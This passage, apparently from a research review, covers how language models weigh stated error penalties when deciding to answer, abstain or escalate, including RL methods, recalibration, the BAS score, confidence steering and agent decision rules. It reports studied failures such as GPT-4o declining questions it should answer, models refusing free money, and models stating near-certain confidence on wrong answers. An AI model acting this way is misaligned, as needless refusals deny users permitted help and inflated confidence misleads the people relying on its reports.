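In the third design, cost-conditioned training, the reward deducts whatever penalty the prompt states for a wrong answer. Suppose half of the training prompts state a penalty of 1 and half a penalty of 10, and the model again has an 80% chance of being right. Always answering earns an average of (0.6 − 1.2)/2 = −0.3 points, always abstaining earns 0, and answering only when the penalty is 1 earns 0.3.

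Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems. For each problem, they drew a random threshold t between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt with the matching penalty of t/(1 − t), and used that penalty in the reward. The trained model made fewer mistakes overall but abstained about equally often at every threshold. It declined too many problems even when t was 0 and wrong answers carried no penalty. They attributed this to noise from training on the full range of thresholds at once, and then tried rewarding stated confidence instead.

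Mohamadi and colleagues found that a model trained with a varying penalty responded to it only weakly. They trained one version of Qwen3.5-4B on MATH with the penalty drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose steadily with the penalty, but by only 8 percentage points from lowest to highest, compared with 34 points across the five specialised versions. A model that ignored the stated penalty would do best by behaving as if it were always 3.6, the average of the five. They also trained a version with a fixed penalty of 3.6, which slightly outperformed the one trained with varying penalties.

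Some models shift that much from prompting alone. In the same paper, GPT-4o declined 5% of graduate-level science questions when the prompt stated no penalty and 21% when it stated a penalty of 100. The questions and penalties were different, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but 8 points is a small return for retraining a model. (GPT-4o was unusual. On medical questions, none of the 11 untrained models in that test ever abstained, at any penalty.)

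### How the penalty gets lost in training

He and colleagues argue that GRPO, the widely used RL algorithm that Wu, Liu and colleagues chose, removed the penalty before the model could learn from it. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each response.

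The size of the penalty has no effect on the update when a group of attempts contains only two different rewards. Suppose the model answers wrongly in four attempts and abstains in the other four. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are −1 and 0, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1 for the wrong answers and +1 for the abstentions. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, which gives the same values. The size of the penalty matters only if the group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare and became rarer as training went on.

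RLEC, the method of He and colleagues, leaves out the division. The results in the example are then −0.5 and +0.5 at a penalty of 1, and −4.5 and +4.5 at a penalty of 9. But the penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1, so a few prompts with very high thresholds can dominate the training. To prevent this, they shrink all three rewards at high thresholds, very little at first and more as training proceeds, which doesn't change the best decision. By the end, a wrong answer at t = 0.9 loses 0.9 points and a right one earns 0.1.

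They tested these choices separately. Putting the division back made the model abstain equally often at every threshold. Shrinking the rewards fully from the start had the same effect, probably because the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer is then always 1 point. Without any shrinking, the model learned to tell the thresholds apart, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply.

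The division can't explain the weak result in *Honesty over Accuracy*, because Mohamadi and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits it. They trained for about 150 steps, compared with nearly 600 for RLEC, and RLEC's response at the strictest threshold only became distinct around the middle of training. Their prompts also stated a penalty, so the model had to work out the confidence threshold it implied, whereas RLEC's prompt states no penalty and instructs the model to answer only if it is at least t confident. RLEC is therefore good evidence that RL can teach a model to follow a stated threshold, but not that a model can learn to derive the threshold from a penalty.

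### New thresholds and new subjects

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 mathematics and HotpotQA questions, with thresholds from 0 to 0.9. Across eight benchmarks, raising the stated threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstention from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on answered questions from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with the older varying-penalty method, with a fixed penalty of 1, or for correctness alone barely changed as the threshold rose. When the RLEC model had to answer every question, it got 57.4% right, only slightly less than the 58.2% achieved after training for correctness alone.

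A finer test on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, varied the threshold in steps of 0.01, up to 0.95. Abstention kept rising smoothly beyond 0.9, the highest threshold in training, and accuracy generally stayed at or above the stated level. Going from 0.9 to 0.95 is equivalent to raising the penalty from 9 to 19, so the model did extrapolate, though over a narrow range and on the kind of problem it had trained on.

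Results on other subjects were mixed. The next table compares RLEC with training for correctness alone, for the 4-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter one. It shows how many percentage points accuracy among answered questions fell below the stated threshold, averaged over thresholds from 0 to 0.9.

| Test | 4B, correctness only | 4B, RLEC | 30B, correctness only | 30B, RLEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
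| AIME (mathematics) | 25.8 | 9.0 | 22.1 | 0.0 |
| HotpotQA | 3.3 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (science) | 3.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 17.5 | 15.7 | 10.8 | 7.2 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 29.2 | 25.9 | 26.5 | 20.9 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (obscure facts) | 38.9 | 38.1 | 37.2 | 36.8 |

The gains were large on mathematics and almost nil on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, both RLEC models scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. He and colleagues point out that errors on such questions tend to come from missing knowledge, which leaves less scope for separating questions the model can answer from those it can't. But these models could answer only 5% to 8% of the questions, so they should have abstained on nearly all of them. The training covered mathematics and questions with supporting passages, so the models may never have learned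 to recognise when they were failing to recall a fact. All eight benchmarks consist of questions, and none involves handing over a decision, such as whether to approve a loan. No prompt states a cost in money.

### The missing baseline

None of the three experiments with varying penalties reports how the same model responds to the same prompts before RL. He et al. compare RLEC with a model trained only for correctness, and Wu, Liu et al. do the same for their method. A model trained this way is a weak substitute for a prompted model without RL, because a reward that gives nothing for abstaining may itself teach a model to stop abstaining. Jha et al. tested their models before RL, but their prompts never stated a cost.

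There is some indirect evidence against this objection to RLEC. The older method used the same prompt and training questions, but its response stayed flat, so the prompt alone can't account for RLEC's success. The thresholds also separated only late in training, which suggests that the model didn't distinguish them at the start. Still, each RLEC result comes from a single training run on a base model, which has had no training in following instructions. An instruction-tuned model might respond better to the prompt alone, so RL would add less.

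### Learning the decision or learning the confidence

A model that states its confidence can also follow a varying penalty if a simple program compares that confidence with the threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this on MATH, using the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*. At penalties of 0 and 1, the model did about as well as the versions trained to abstain directly. At a penalty of 10, it got 42.7% of the problems right and 2.6% wrong, compared with 62.9% and 2.8% for the version trained at that penalty. The comparison favours direct training because it sets one model against five that were each trained for a single penalty.

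He and colleagues compared single models. With 4 billion parameters, the confidence model had a higher average score across the benchmarks than RLEC, 0.173 against 0.153. With 30 billion parameters, RLEC scored higher, 0.188 against 0.146. The confidence model was partly handicapped by stating its confidence only in steps of 10 percentage points. Moving the threshold between 80% and 90% therefore couldn't change its choices, while RLEC changed its behaviour in much smaller steps. The same coarseness may have affected the MATH test, where the confidence model made almost identical choices at thresholds of 67% and 83%.

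## When is it better to supply the probability or apply the rule outside the model?

A developer who knows the cost of a mistake can have an ordinary program make the decision instead of the model. The model makes a prediction, and the program computes the decision threshold, compares it with an estimate of the probability that the prediction is right, and chooses. The program always makes the comparison correctly, and adapting it to a new cost ratio means changing one number. A developer can also put the estimated probability in the prompt and let the model decide, but both approaches depend on the estimate.

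### Correct arithmetic with a wrong estimate

For example, a shop might use a model to judge refund claims, where paying a false claim costs ten times as much as having an employee review it. The model predicts that a claim is genuine, but its predictions on similar past claims were right only 85% of the time. Paying the claim would therefore cost 1.5 times as much as review on average, so a program outside the model sends it to an employee.

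For the next claim, the program uses the model's stated confidence of 97%, calculates an expected cost of 10 × 0.03 = 0.3, and pays. But if the model is right only 70% of the time when it states 97%, the expected cost of paying is 10 × 0.3 = 3, three times the cost of escalating. The program will repeat this error on every similar claim, even though all the calculations in its records will be correct.

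This is why applying the rule to stated confidence afterwards reduced the losses in Wang and colleagues' experiment but left every model below zero on the hardest questions. There is also some doubt about what stated confidence measures. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that stated confidence predicts whether a model will later abstain better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

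The usual remedy is recalibration. The developer collects cases with known answers, checks how often the model was right at each level of confidence, and uses those frequencies in place of the model's own probabilities. The 97% in the refund example becomes 70%, and the program escalates.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Qwen3-14B answered 2,000 short questions from TriviaQA, and a filter released each answer only if its estimated probability of being right exceeded the threshold. The estimate came from asking the same model whether the answer was true and comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False". The table averages results over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, and always abstaining scores 0.

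| Method | Answered | Wrong among answered | Score, TriviaQA | Score, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.1412 | −0.2786 |
| Best of four RL methods | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.0091 | −0.0225 |
| Filter, raw estimate | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.0752 | −0.2294 |
| Filter, recalibrated estimate | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.0242 | −0.0308 |
| Filter, trained estimator | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.0425 | −0.0120 |

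The first two filters used the same answers and the same rule, but recalibrating on 500 other questions turned a loss into a gain. At a threshold of 0.85, however, the recalibrated filter released only two of the 2,000 answers, because hardly any estimates were that high. Recalibration corrects the numbers without improving the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The last filter used a separate estimator, trained on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong, that was better at telling them apart, and it released 21% of the answers at 0.85.

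The table shows that a developer can get a useful gain without changing how the model answers. Training one estimator took about 40 minutes, compared with two hours for each RL run. The table doesn't show that RL is weaker in general, because the RL methods trained on about a quarter as many questions as the estimator and their results varied a lot between runs.

None of these methods beat always abstaining on NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions. The filters were calibrated on TriviaQA, and the calibration didn't carry over. Moon found the same problem with small models. An external threshold calibrated on TriviaQA did worse than always abstaining on PopQA at a threshold of 0.75. One calibrated on PopQA was too cautious on TriviaQA at 0.5, but still useful. The number of labelled cases matters too. At 0.75, the released version of OLMo 3 lost points with a filter calibrated on 100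 questions but gained points with one calibrated on 200.

### Measuring whether confidence is good enough

A filter that works at one threshold may fail at another. To measure confidence across all of them, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, propose the Behavioral Alignment Score. They imagine a user with decision threshold t who accepts an answer whenever the model's stated confidence s is at least t, and they score the result with the matching penalty of t/(1 − t). Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the score for one answer is

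s if the answer is right, and s + ln(1 − s) if it is wrong,

where ln is the natural logarithm. BAS is the average over all questions. A wrong answer scores −1.40 at 90% confidence and −3.62 at 99%, while the most that a right answer can earn is 1.

If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a probability s, the expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s), which is highest when s = p. With p at 80%, a model averages 0.48 by stating 80%, 0.42 by stating 60% and only 0.07 by stating 99%. The reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* also averages over thresholds, but it limits the loss from a wrong answer to 1 point. BAS has no such limit, so a few very confident mistakes can largely determine the score. BAS therefore suits a developer who expects some very high penalties. For other cases, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues allow the thresholds to have different weights.

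The 12 models tested included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3, but no flagship from 2026. All 12 scored above zero on MedQA's multiple-choice questions (0.39 to 0.76) and below zero on SimpleQA's questions about obscure facts (−3.86 to −0.48). GPT-4o scored 0.70 on MedQA and −5.06 on AIME, so a developer who finds a model's confidence reliable on one task can't assume it will be reliable on another.

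BAS also distinguishes models that score about the same on a more common measure. On SimpleQA, the stated confidence of Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral's medium-sized model was off by an average of 68 and 69 percentage points, but their BAS was −2.97 and −1.26. Llama was more often nearly certain when it was wrong, which hurts a user far more when wrong answers carry a heavy penalty.

Changing the prompt to ask for three candidate answers, with a probability for each, raised BAS for all five models tested this way, and Llama's reached −0.25. Recalibration raised Llama's score further, to 0.024, and brought the other four models' scores close to zero as well.

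So recalibration removed the losses but did little better than always abstaining. Llama was right on 19.4% of the questions. If it had stated 19.4% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.194 + 0.806 × ln(0.806), or about 0.020. The recalibrated confidence was barely more useful than knowing the model's overall accuracy. With estimates like these, a program with a high threshold would correctly reject nearly everything, and the developer would need a better model or estimator.

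### Passing the estimate to the model

Sometimes a model has options besides acting or escalating. An agent, a model that takes a series of actions with tools, can often gather more information before it commits. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) treats this as a sequence of choices in which each search or test multiplies the final reward by a discount factor below 1, and only a correct final answer earns a reward. The method estimates the relevant probabilities and writes them into the prompt, but leaves the choices to the model.

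In one question-answering task, Qwen3-8B could answer from memory or first retrieve a document. Let p be its chance of being right from memory, r its chance after retrieval, and γ the discount factor for retrieving. The model should retrieve when γr is at least p. For example, if p is 30% and r is 58%, it should retrieve at γ = 0.6, where γr is about 0.35, but answer from memory at γ = 0.4, where γr is about 0.23.

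Every prompt stated the discount γ and r. The new method added an estimate of p, based on the model's stated confidence and recalibrated on separate questions. With thinking on, the model adjusted its retrieval to the discount much more than before, but the average reward rose only slightly, from 0.283 to 0.293. Never retrieving earned 0.226, and always retrieving earned 0.213. A developer who has all three numbers can make the comparison in one line of code, but the results table doesn't include a program that does this.

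In the coding task, the agent had to answer a question about a data file without knowing the file's format, such as whether commas or tabs separated the columns. It could test one aspect of the format at a time or run code based on a guess. A small separate model used hints in the filename to estimate the probability of each format. The prompt stated the relative cost of running tests and code, which varied between tasks. The table shows the average reward.

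| Qwen3-8B | Without the probabilities | With the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 0.229 | 0.240 |
| Trained with RL | 0.259 | 0.268 |

An agent trained with RL but without the probabilities in its prompt always ran a test before any code, whatever the costs. An agent trained the same way with the probabilities in its prompt sometimes ran code first, and did so more often when the cost of running code was low. Ding and colleagues conclude that RL failed to teach the first agent what it could infer from the filenames. This is good evidence that training doesn't always replace information in the prompt, since the first agent had seen both the filenames and the varying costs.

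RL still added more than the probabilities did, and the two worked best together. The combination beat plain RL only in the two settings where running code cost no more than a test. In the other two, testing first is usually sensible, so that fixed habit did little harm. The habit may also have been hard for RL to change, because the untrained agent never ran code first without the probabilities, which left little for RL to reinforce. Similarly, Granite rarely said "I don't know" before its training.

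The agent needs reasonably good probabilities. The format that the small model rated most likely was right 67% of the time. When Ding and colleagues lowered this accuracy to 52% by corrupting some of the predictions, the agent's reward dropped to 0.251, slightly below that of the RL agent that received no probabilities. When they assigned 95% probability to wrong formats, the reward was 0.203, lower than the untrained agent's.

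The agent must also be able to use the probabilities it is given. In a simpler game, one of three boxes held a prize, and Qwen3-8B could pay to check a box or commit to one. Given the probabilities, it followed the best strategy in 94 of 100 games with thinking on, but in only 20 with thinking off. Most of Moon's small models barely applied a threshold even when the prompt supplied the probability. Supplying the probability is therefore more likely to help when the model reasons at length and nobody has written down the best strategy for the task. If the strategy is a formula, code will apply it more reliably.

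### What each approach needs

| | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Rule in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | In words or numbers | In numbers, varied across the training data | In numbers, for each decision |
| Probability | Supplied, or the model's own estimate | Supplied, or the model's own estimate, which training may improve | A calibrated estimate for each case |
| Access to the model's weights | No | Yes | No, unless the developer trains the estimator |
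| A point where code can stop the action | No | No | Yes |

Applying the rule in code requires the most precise inputs. A prompt can state that a mistake would embarrass a customer, but code needs a number for how many escalations would be as bad as that embarrassment. If nobody can quantify the harm of a mistake, a developer may still be able to set an acceptable level of risk. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a gate based on such a level, which uses held-out examples and leaves the model unchanged.

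An earlier method had the model estimate the costs as well. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DeLLMa*, applied it to problems such as which crop a farmer should plant. The model lists the relevant unknowns, such as the weather, and rates how likely each outcome is. It then ranks combinations of actions and outcomes by how well they serve the user's goal. A statistical model converts the rankings into numerical values, and a program picks the action with the highest expected value. *DeLLMa* reports accuracy gains of up to 40% over other prompting methods. A user can inspect every number, but the chosen action may still be wrong if the model misjudges the probabilities or what the user wants. The method is meant for single, high-stakes decisions with a short list of options.

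For routine decisions with known costs and a few hundred labelled cases, such as the refund claims, a rule in code is probably the best starting point. Such a rule is much harder to use with an agent that takes many small actions. An agent repairing a payment system may read 30 files, edit five and run dozens of commands, and it may be unclear which step is the decision the program should check.

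Checking every step doesn't solve this. A job might have 50 steps, each 99% likely to be right, where any wrong step ruins the job at a cost of 50 escalations. At each step the program calculates an expected cost of 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 escalations, which is less than the cost of escalating, so it lets the agent continue. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 steps are right is only about 61%, so the expected cost of the whole job is about 20 escalations, compared with 1 for handing it to a person at the start.

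The program could instead plan over the whole job. In the three-box game, Ding and colleagues calculate the best strategy by working backwards from the last box. This method requires a list of every action and outcome, which nobody has for an open-ended job. Calibration is also harder, because a developer often can't tell which of the 50 steps caused a failure.

It is more practical to check only the actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a payment or publishing a change, since these usually go through a tool that the developer controls. The program then needs the probability that all the work leading up to that action was right, and current agents may not provide a usable estimate. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) scores agents' confidence with BAS and finds large negative values, because both stated confidence and estimates from repeated sampling were close to their maximum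 on failed runs.

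## Which step between the stated cost and the action fails?

Applying the threshold rule in code avoids a model's poor decisions but doesn't explain them. A model that answers despite a heavy penalty for errors may have no usable estimate of its chance of being right, or it may have one that doesn't affect the decision. It may compare its confidence with a threshold that doesn't change with the stated penalty. Or it may not treat the penalty as an amount at all.

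### Is there a usable confidence?

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tests how a model's confidence affects whether it abstains, in four phases. The researchers converted 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, into multiple-choice questions with four options. In the first phase, the models had to pick an option, and in the second they could also abstain. In the third, the researchers altered one model's internal activations to raise or lower its confidence. In the fourth, the prompt stated a confidence threshold for answering.

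The models were GPT-4o, Google's Gemma 3 27B, an 80-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Next and a 671-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-V3 family. The prompts asked for a single number and no reasoning.

In the first phase, the model could not abstain, and its confidence was measured in two ways. The first measure was the probability it assigned to its chosen option. These probabilities were much too high, so Kumaran and colleagues recalibrated them on another 1,000 questions by dividing the options' internal scores by a constant before converting the scores to probabilities. For DeepSeek the constant was 29.3. An option that leads three equal rivals by 29.3 points has a raw probability of almost exactly 100% but a recalibrated probability of 48%. The second measure was the confidence the model stated in a separate call, where it placed its answer in one of ten classes from "No chance"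 to "Almost certain".

When one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, the recalibrated probability ranks the right answer higher 63% to 75% of the time, depending on the model. Stated confidence does so 53% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models therefore contain some information about whether their answers to these questions are right, but not much, and their stated confidence reflects even less of it.

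A weak confidence estimate lowers a model's score under any rule, but it doesn't explain why abstention stays flat. A model with noisy estimates should still abstain more as the penalty rises, unless nearly all its estimates are close to 100%. That may be true of some of the overconfident models, but not of GPT-5-nano, which kept answering in RiskEval despite its low stated confidence.

### Does the confidence affect the decision?

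In the second phase, the prompt included a warning that some questions might have no right option and that it was better to be safe than sorry, although every question did have a right option. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything.

Kumaran and colleagues used the confidence from the first phase to predict which questions a model would decline. For GPT-4o, confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the question's difficulty, the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia, or any feature of the question's content that they measured. But confidence left most of the variation unexplained, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106 (1 would be perfect prediction).

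The fitted curves also give each model's implicit threshold, the confidence at which it abstains half the time. The threshold was 77% for GPT-4o, 74% for DeepSeek, 68% for Qwen and 38% for Gemma. GPT-4o's figure is uncertain, because the coefficients Kumaran and colleagues report for confidence alone imply 56%. The thresholds still vary widely between models, as they did for escalation in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tests.

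In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence causes abstention or is only correlated with it. They subtracted Gemma's average activations on 25 questions with a low confidence margin from its average activations on 25 with a high margin. They then added this difference to Gemma's activations, or subtracted it, while the model processed 500 new questions. Gemma normally abstained on about 28% of them. The strongest shift towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest shift towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

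They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in how the model used its confidence. This division is less convincing than the steering itself, because the confidence margin is the probability of the best real option minus the probability of abstaining. Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when that margin was negative. The measured "shift in confidence" is therefore a shift in the quantity that determines whether Gemma abstains, and the steering vector may partly represent a readiness to abstain rather than an estimate of being right.

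The accuracy figures are another reason for caution. Between the two extremes of steering, Gemma went from answering 33.5% of questions to answering 93%, and its accuracy on them fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. This implies that about 51% of the additional answers were right. Gemma was therefore only slightly less likely to be right on the questions it declined under low-confidence steering than on those it answered.

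In all four models, stated confidence and the recalibrated probability each improved the prediction of abstention, even when the prediction already used the other. In Gemma, the activations just before the answer contained information about whether the model would later abstain that neither measure captured. Kumaran and colleagues tested several explanations but couldn't identify what this information was. Confidence seems to affect the decision to abstain, but other factors do too.

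### What happens when the prompt states a threshold?

In the fourth phase, the prompt told the model to rate its chance of being right from 0 to 100 without writing the number down. The model was to answer if its rating was above a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. Otherwise, it was to output "5" to ask a better-informed model for advice. In this report's terms, asking for advice is closer to escalating than to abstaining.

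All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, although Gemma did so only after a change of wording. The threshold and the model's own confidence affected GPT-4o's decisions about equally. The next table describes the curves that Kumaran and colleagues fitted to these decisions. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would have 1, 80% and 0 in the three columns.

| Model | Threshold points offset by one point of confidence | Threshold at which it abstains half the time when 80% confident | Rise in threshold that takes abstention from 20% to 80% |
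|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | 46% | 86 points |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 1.49 | 67% | 81 points |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | 76% | 109 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | 54% | 46 points |

(The last column follows from the slopes of the fitted curves.)

GPT-4o was too cautious. When its confidence is c%, it abstains half the time at a threshold of about (1.80c − 97.6)%. At 80% confidence, that threshold is 46%, so the model often declines questions it should answer. Below about 54% confidence, it abstains more often than it answers even at a threshold of 0%, where it should always answer. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o treats a mistake as worse than an unnecessary abstention, even though the prompt includes no cost for either.

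DeepSeek answers too readily, although it looks nearly ideal in the first two columns. Its 76% leaves out the effect of a question's difficulty, which the fitted model also includes. For a question of average difficulty, the coefficients give about 97%. DeepSeek also responds very gradually to the threshold, as the last column shows. Moving the threshold across the whole scale wouldn't take its abstention rate on a given question from 20% to 80%.

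Gemma's results depended on the prompt's wording. With the prompt that worked for the other three models, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on an average of 34.4% above that. The effect of the threshold was not statistically significant. Overconfidence can't fully explain this, because at a threshold of 100% the model should decline every question, since confidence can't exceed 100%.

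Kumaran and colleagues then had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at the 100% threshold. For the main experiment, they used the paraphrase that produced 100% abstention at that threshold. Choosing a prompt this way favours a strong response to the threshold, so the Gemma row in the table shows what the model can do with a well-chosen prompt, not what a developer should expect from a first attempt.

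The prompt search is still informative, because the first prompt alone would have suggested that Gemma ignores thresholds. RiskEval reached a similar conclusion, that models ignore penalties, after trying two wordings.

### From a penalty to a threshold

A model given a threshold only has to compare it with its confidence, but a model given a penalty must first derive the threshold or do an equivalent calculation. If models can make the comparison but don't do that calculation, they will respond to thresholds but not to penalties, which is roughly how the results of this experiment differ from those of RiskEval.

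GPT-4o's fitted curve shows how large the response would be if the conversion worked. For a question with 80% confidence, it gives the following abstention rates at the thresholds matching four penalties in RiskEval's range.

| Penalty λ | Matching threshold | Predicted abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 23% |
| 1 | 50% | 53% |
| 10 | 91% | 81% |
| 100 | 99% | 85% |

A model with this curve would show a large change across the range, even though it follows thresholds only loosely. Most of the change would come at penalties below 10, so an experiment that tested only heavy penalties could miss it.

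RiskEval didn't include GPT-4o, but in Mohamadi and colleagues' test, stating a penalty of 100 raised GPT-4o's abstention by only 16 points. The curve predicts a rise of about 66 points between thresholds of 0% and 99%. When Wu, Tam and colleagues had GPT-4o make the decision in a separate call, it responded clearly to the size of the penalty. Together, these results suggest that GPT-4o can use a penalty but usually doesn't do the necessary calculation when it has to reply immediately.

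Most of the smaller models that Moon tested didn't follow a threshold even when the prompt stated it, so the conversion can't be the only obstacle for them.

The two experiments also used different models. RiskEval asked for a "best answer" and a confidence level, and treated abstaining as a way to avoid a loss. Kumaran and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and offered advice as the alternative to answering. Their prompt also told the model to rate its answer, compare the rating with the threshold, and then choose. The models may have followed their thresholds because of these instructions, in which case a penalty with equally explicit instructions might work as well.

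A test to separate these explanations would keep the model, questions, answer format and description of abstaining the same, and change only how the prompt expresses the incentive. With penalties of 1, 3 and 9, the test should include many questions on which the model's confidence, measured in advance without an option to abstain, is between 50% and 90%. Each version of the prompt also needs several paraphrases, because a single wording would have given the wrong result for Gemma.

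| Prompt states | If the model fails to convert the penalty | If it fails to compare confidence with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | Abstention stays flat | Abstention stays flat |
| Threshold only | Abstention rises | Abstention stays flat |
| Penalty and matching threshold | Abstention rises | Abstention stays flat |
| Penalty and the formula λ/(1 + λ) | Abstention rises if the model does the arithmetic | Abstention stays flat |

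All four prompts should include the same decision procedure, and a second set should omit it. If the penalty-only prompt works with the procedure but fails without it, the model can convert the penalty to a threshold but needs an instruction to apply it. One more call could request the threshold that matches a penalty of 9, without including a question. If the model returns "90%" but still ignores the penalty when answering questions, it can do the conversion but doesn't use it.

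### Why answering might be the default

If a penalty doesn't move the threshold, the most common explanation is that the threshold comes from the way developers grade models. Ordinary grading gives no points for either a wrong answer or an abstention. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. One abstains on those 40 and gets 60 points. The other guesses and averages 68. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the guessing model would average 36.

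In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues argue that grading with no penalty for wrong answers keeps models guessing, because it sets the confidence threshold for answering at 0%. They want the tests that developers already compete on to penalize wrong answers by a stated amount. If that amount varied between tests, developers would have a reason to build models that take it into account.

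Training for reasoning may strengthen the habit of answering. Kirichenko and colleagues found in *AbstentionBench* (2025) that reasoning training made models worse at declining unanswerable questions, even in mathematics and science. The earlier comparison of six model families also suggested this. One possible reason is that the training rewards only correct final answers, so abstaining earns no more than a wrong answer. But recognizing that a question is unanswerable is different from declining to answer because the penalty for a wrong answer is high.

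A habit of answering fits some of the results from Kumaran and colleagues. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of questions despite the advice to be safe, so they left it out of their analysis. The habit doesn't fit GPT-4o or DeepSeek, which abstained on 57% and 82% of the questions after the same advice. If grading gives models a default threshold near zero, either later training or a sentence in the prompt can evidently override it.

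### Costs without an uncertain answer

Perhaps models don't treat a stated cost as an amount. Removing the uncertainty can test this, because the model then only has to weigh one amount against another. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked six models to act as a user's personal assistant and accept or reject offers. Each offer paid the user between €0.10 and €1,000 to wait longer for an appointment, walk to a new location, wait for food while hungry, or receive a painful electric shock.

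Here, the price of an inconvenience is the payment at which the model accepts it half the time. An hour's wait for an appointment was priced at €0.20 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and €11.09 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For a shock at half of the user's pain tolerance, the price was about €5 with Claude and about €149 with GPT-4o, while Mixtral 8x22B refused every offer.

No price is correct here, because the prompts don't say what the user's time or comfort is worth. Like an implicit threshold, the price shows what a model does when the prompt doesn't specify one. A model can still be inconsistent. If it accepts €9 for an inconvenience, it should accept €10 for the same one, and it should accept money when there is no inconvenience.

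The models mostly passed the first of these checks. They usually switched from rejecting to accepting at a fairly clear payment and kept accepting as the payment grew. This suggests that models can treat amounts in a prompt as quantities. It is also consistent with the gambling test, in which models that mishandled payoffs on exam questions usually declined bad bets.

Some models, however, suddenly rejected payments of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000, most noticeably DeepSeek-V3 for the appointment and Llama 3.3 70B for the food delivery. Every model also rejected or undervalued free money in at least one scenario, in some cases turning down €1,000 for waiting 0 minutes. When Cedro and colleagues asked why, models often replied that such an offer was suspicious, which is also why people sometimes reject free offers. In these cases, the models seem to use the amount as a clue about the offer as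 well as a quantity to weigh.

Small changes in the prompt also moved the prices. The table shows the price of an hour's wait for an appointment under four versions.

| Model | Original prompt | With chain of thought | Written in the first person | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | under €0.10 | €1.19 | €0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €0.92 | €0.92 | over €1,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | €1.82 | €1.51 | €4.41 | €4.26 |
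| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €3.23 | €2.49 | €4.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €0.55 | €2.93 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €10.50 | €6.74 | €5.94 |

Llama's price barely changed when the prompt named a different kind of appointment or the user's gender, but it rose more than a thousandfold when the prompt was in Chinese. Cedro and colleagues also found that, with random sampling turned off, Gemini accepted or rejected one offer depending on a single blank space.

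Chain of thought removed many of the inconsistencies. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o stopped rejecting free money, and Llama, Mixtral and Claude rejected it less often. The rejections at round payments also became much rarer. But chain of thought lowered every model's price, Mixtral's by a factor of about 14, and made the point at which each model switched from rejecting to accepting less clear. A model can work out by reasoning that free money is worth taking, but not what an hour of the user's time is worth, so a developer who cares about that should put the figure in the prompt. Cedro and colleagues didn't test whether the models would then apply it.

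### Knowing the rule and not following it

A model might do every step but the last correctly, conclude that it should escalate, and then act anyway. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein et al., 2025) measured a similar failure in Gemma 2 27B, an older Google model. In a game, the model repeatedly pressed one of several buttons with unknown average rewards. The prompt asked it to write out a standard algorithm that gives extra weight to rarely tried buttons, calculate each button's value, and press the button with the highest one.

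The model's calculations identified the right button in 87% of its responses. Even with a correct calculation, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time and the right button only 21% of the time. (The introduction gives 64% for the first figure.)

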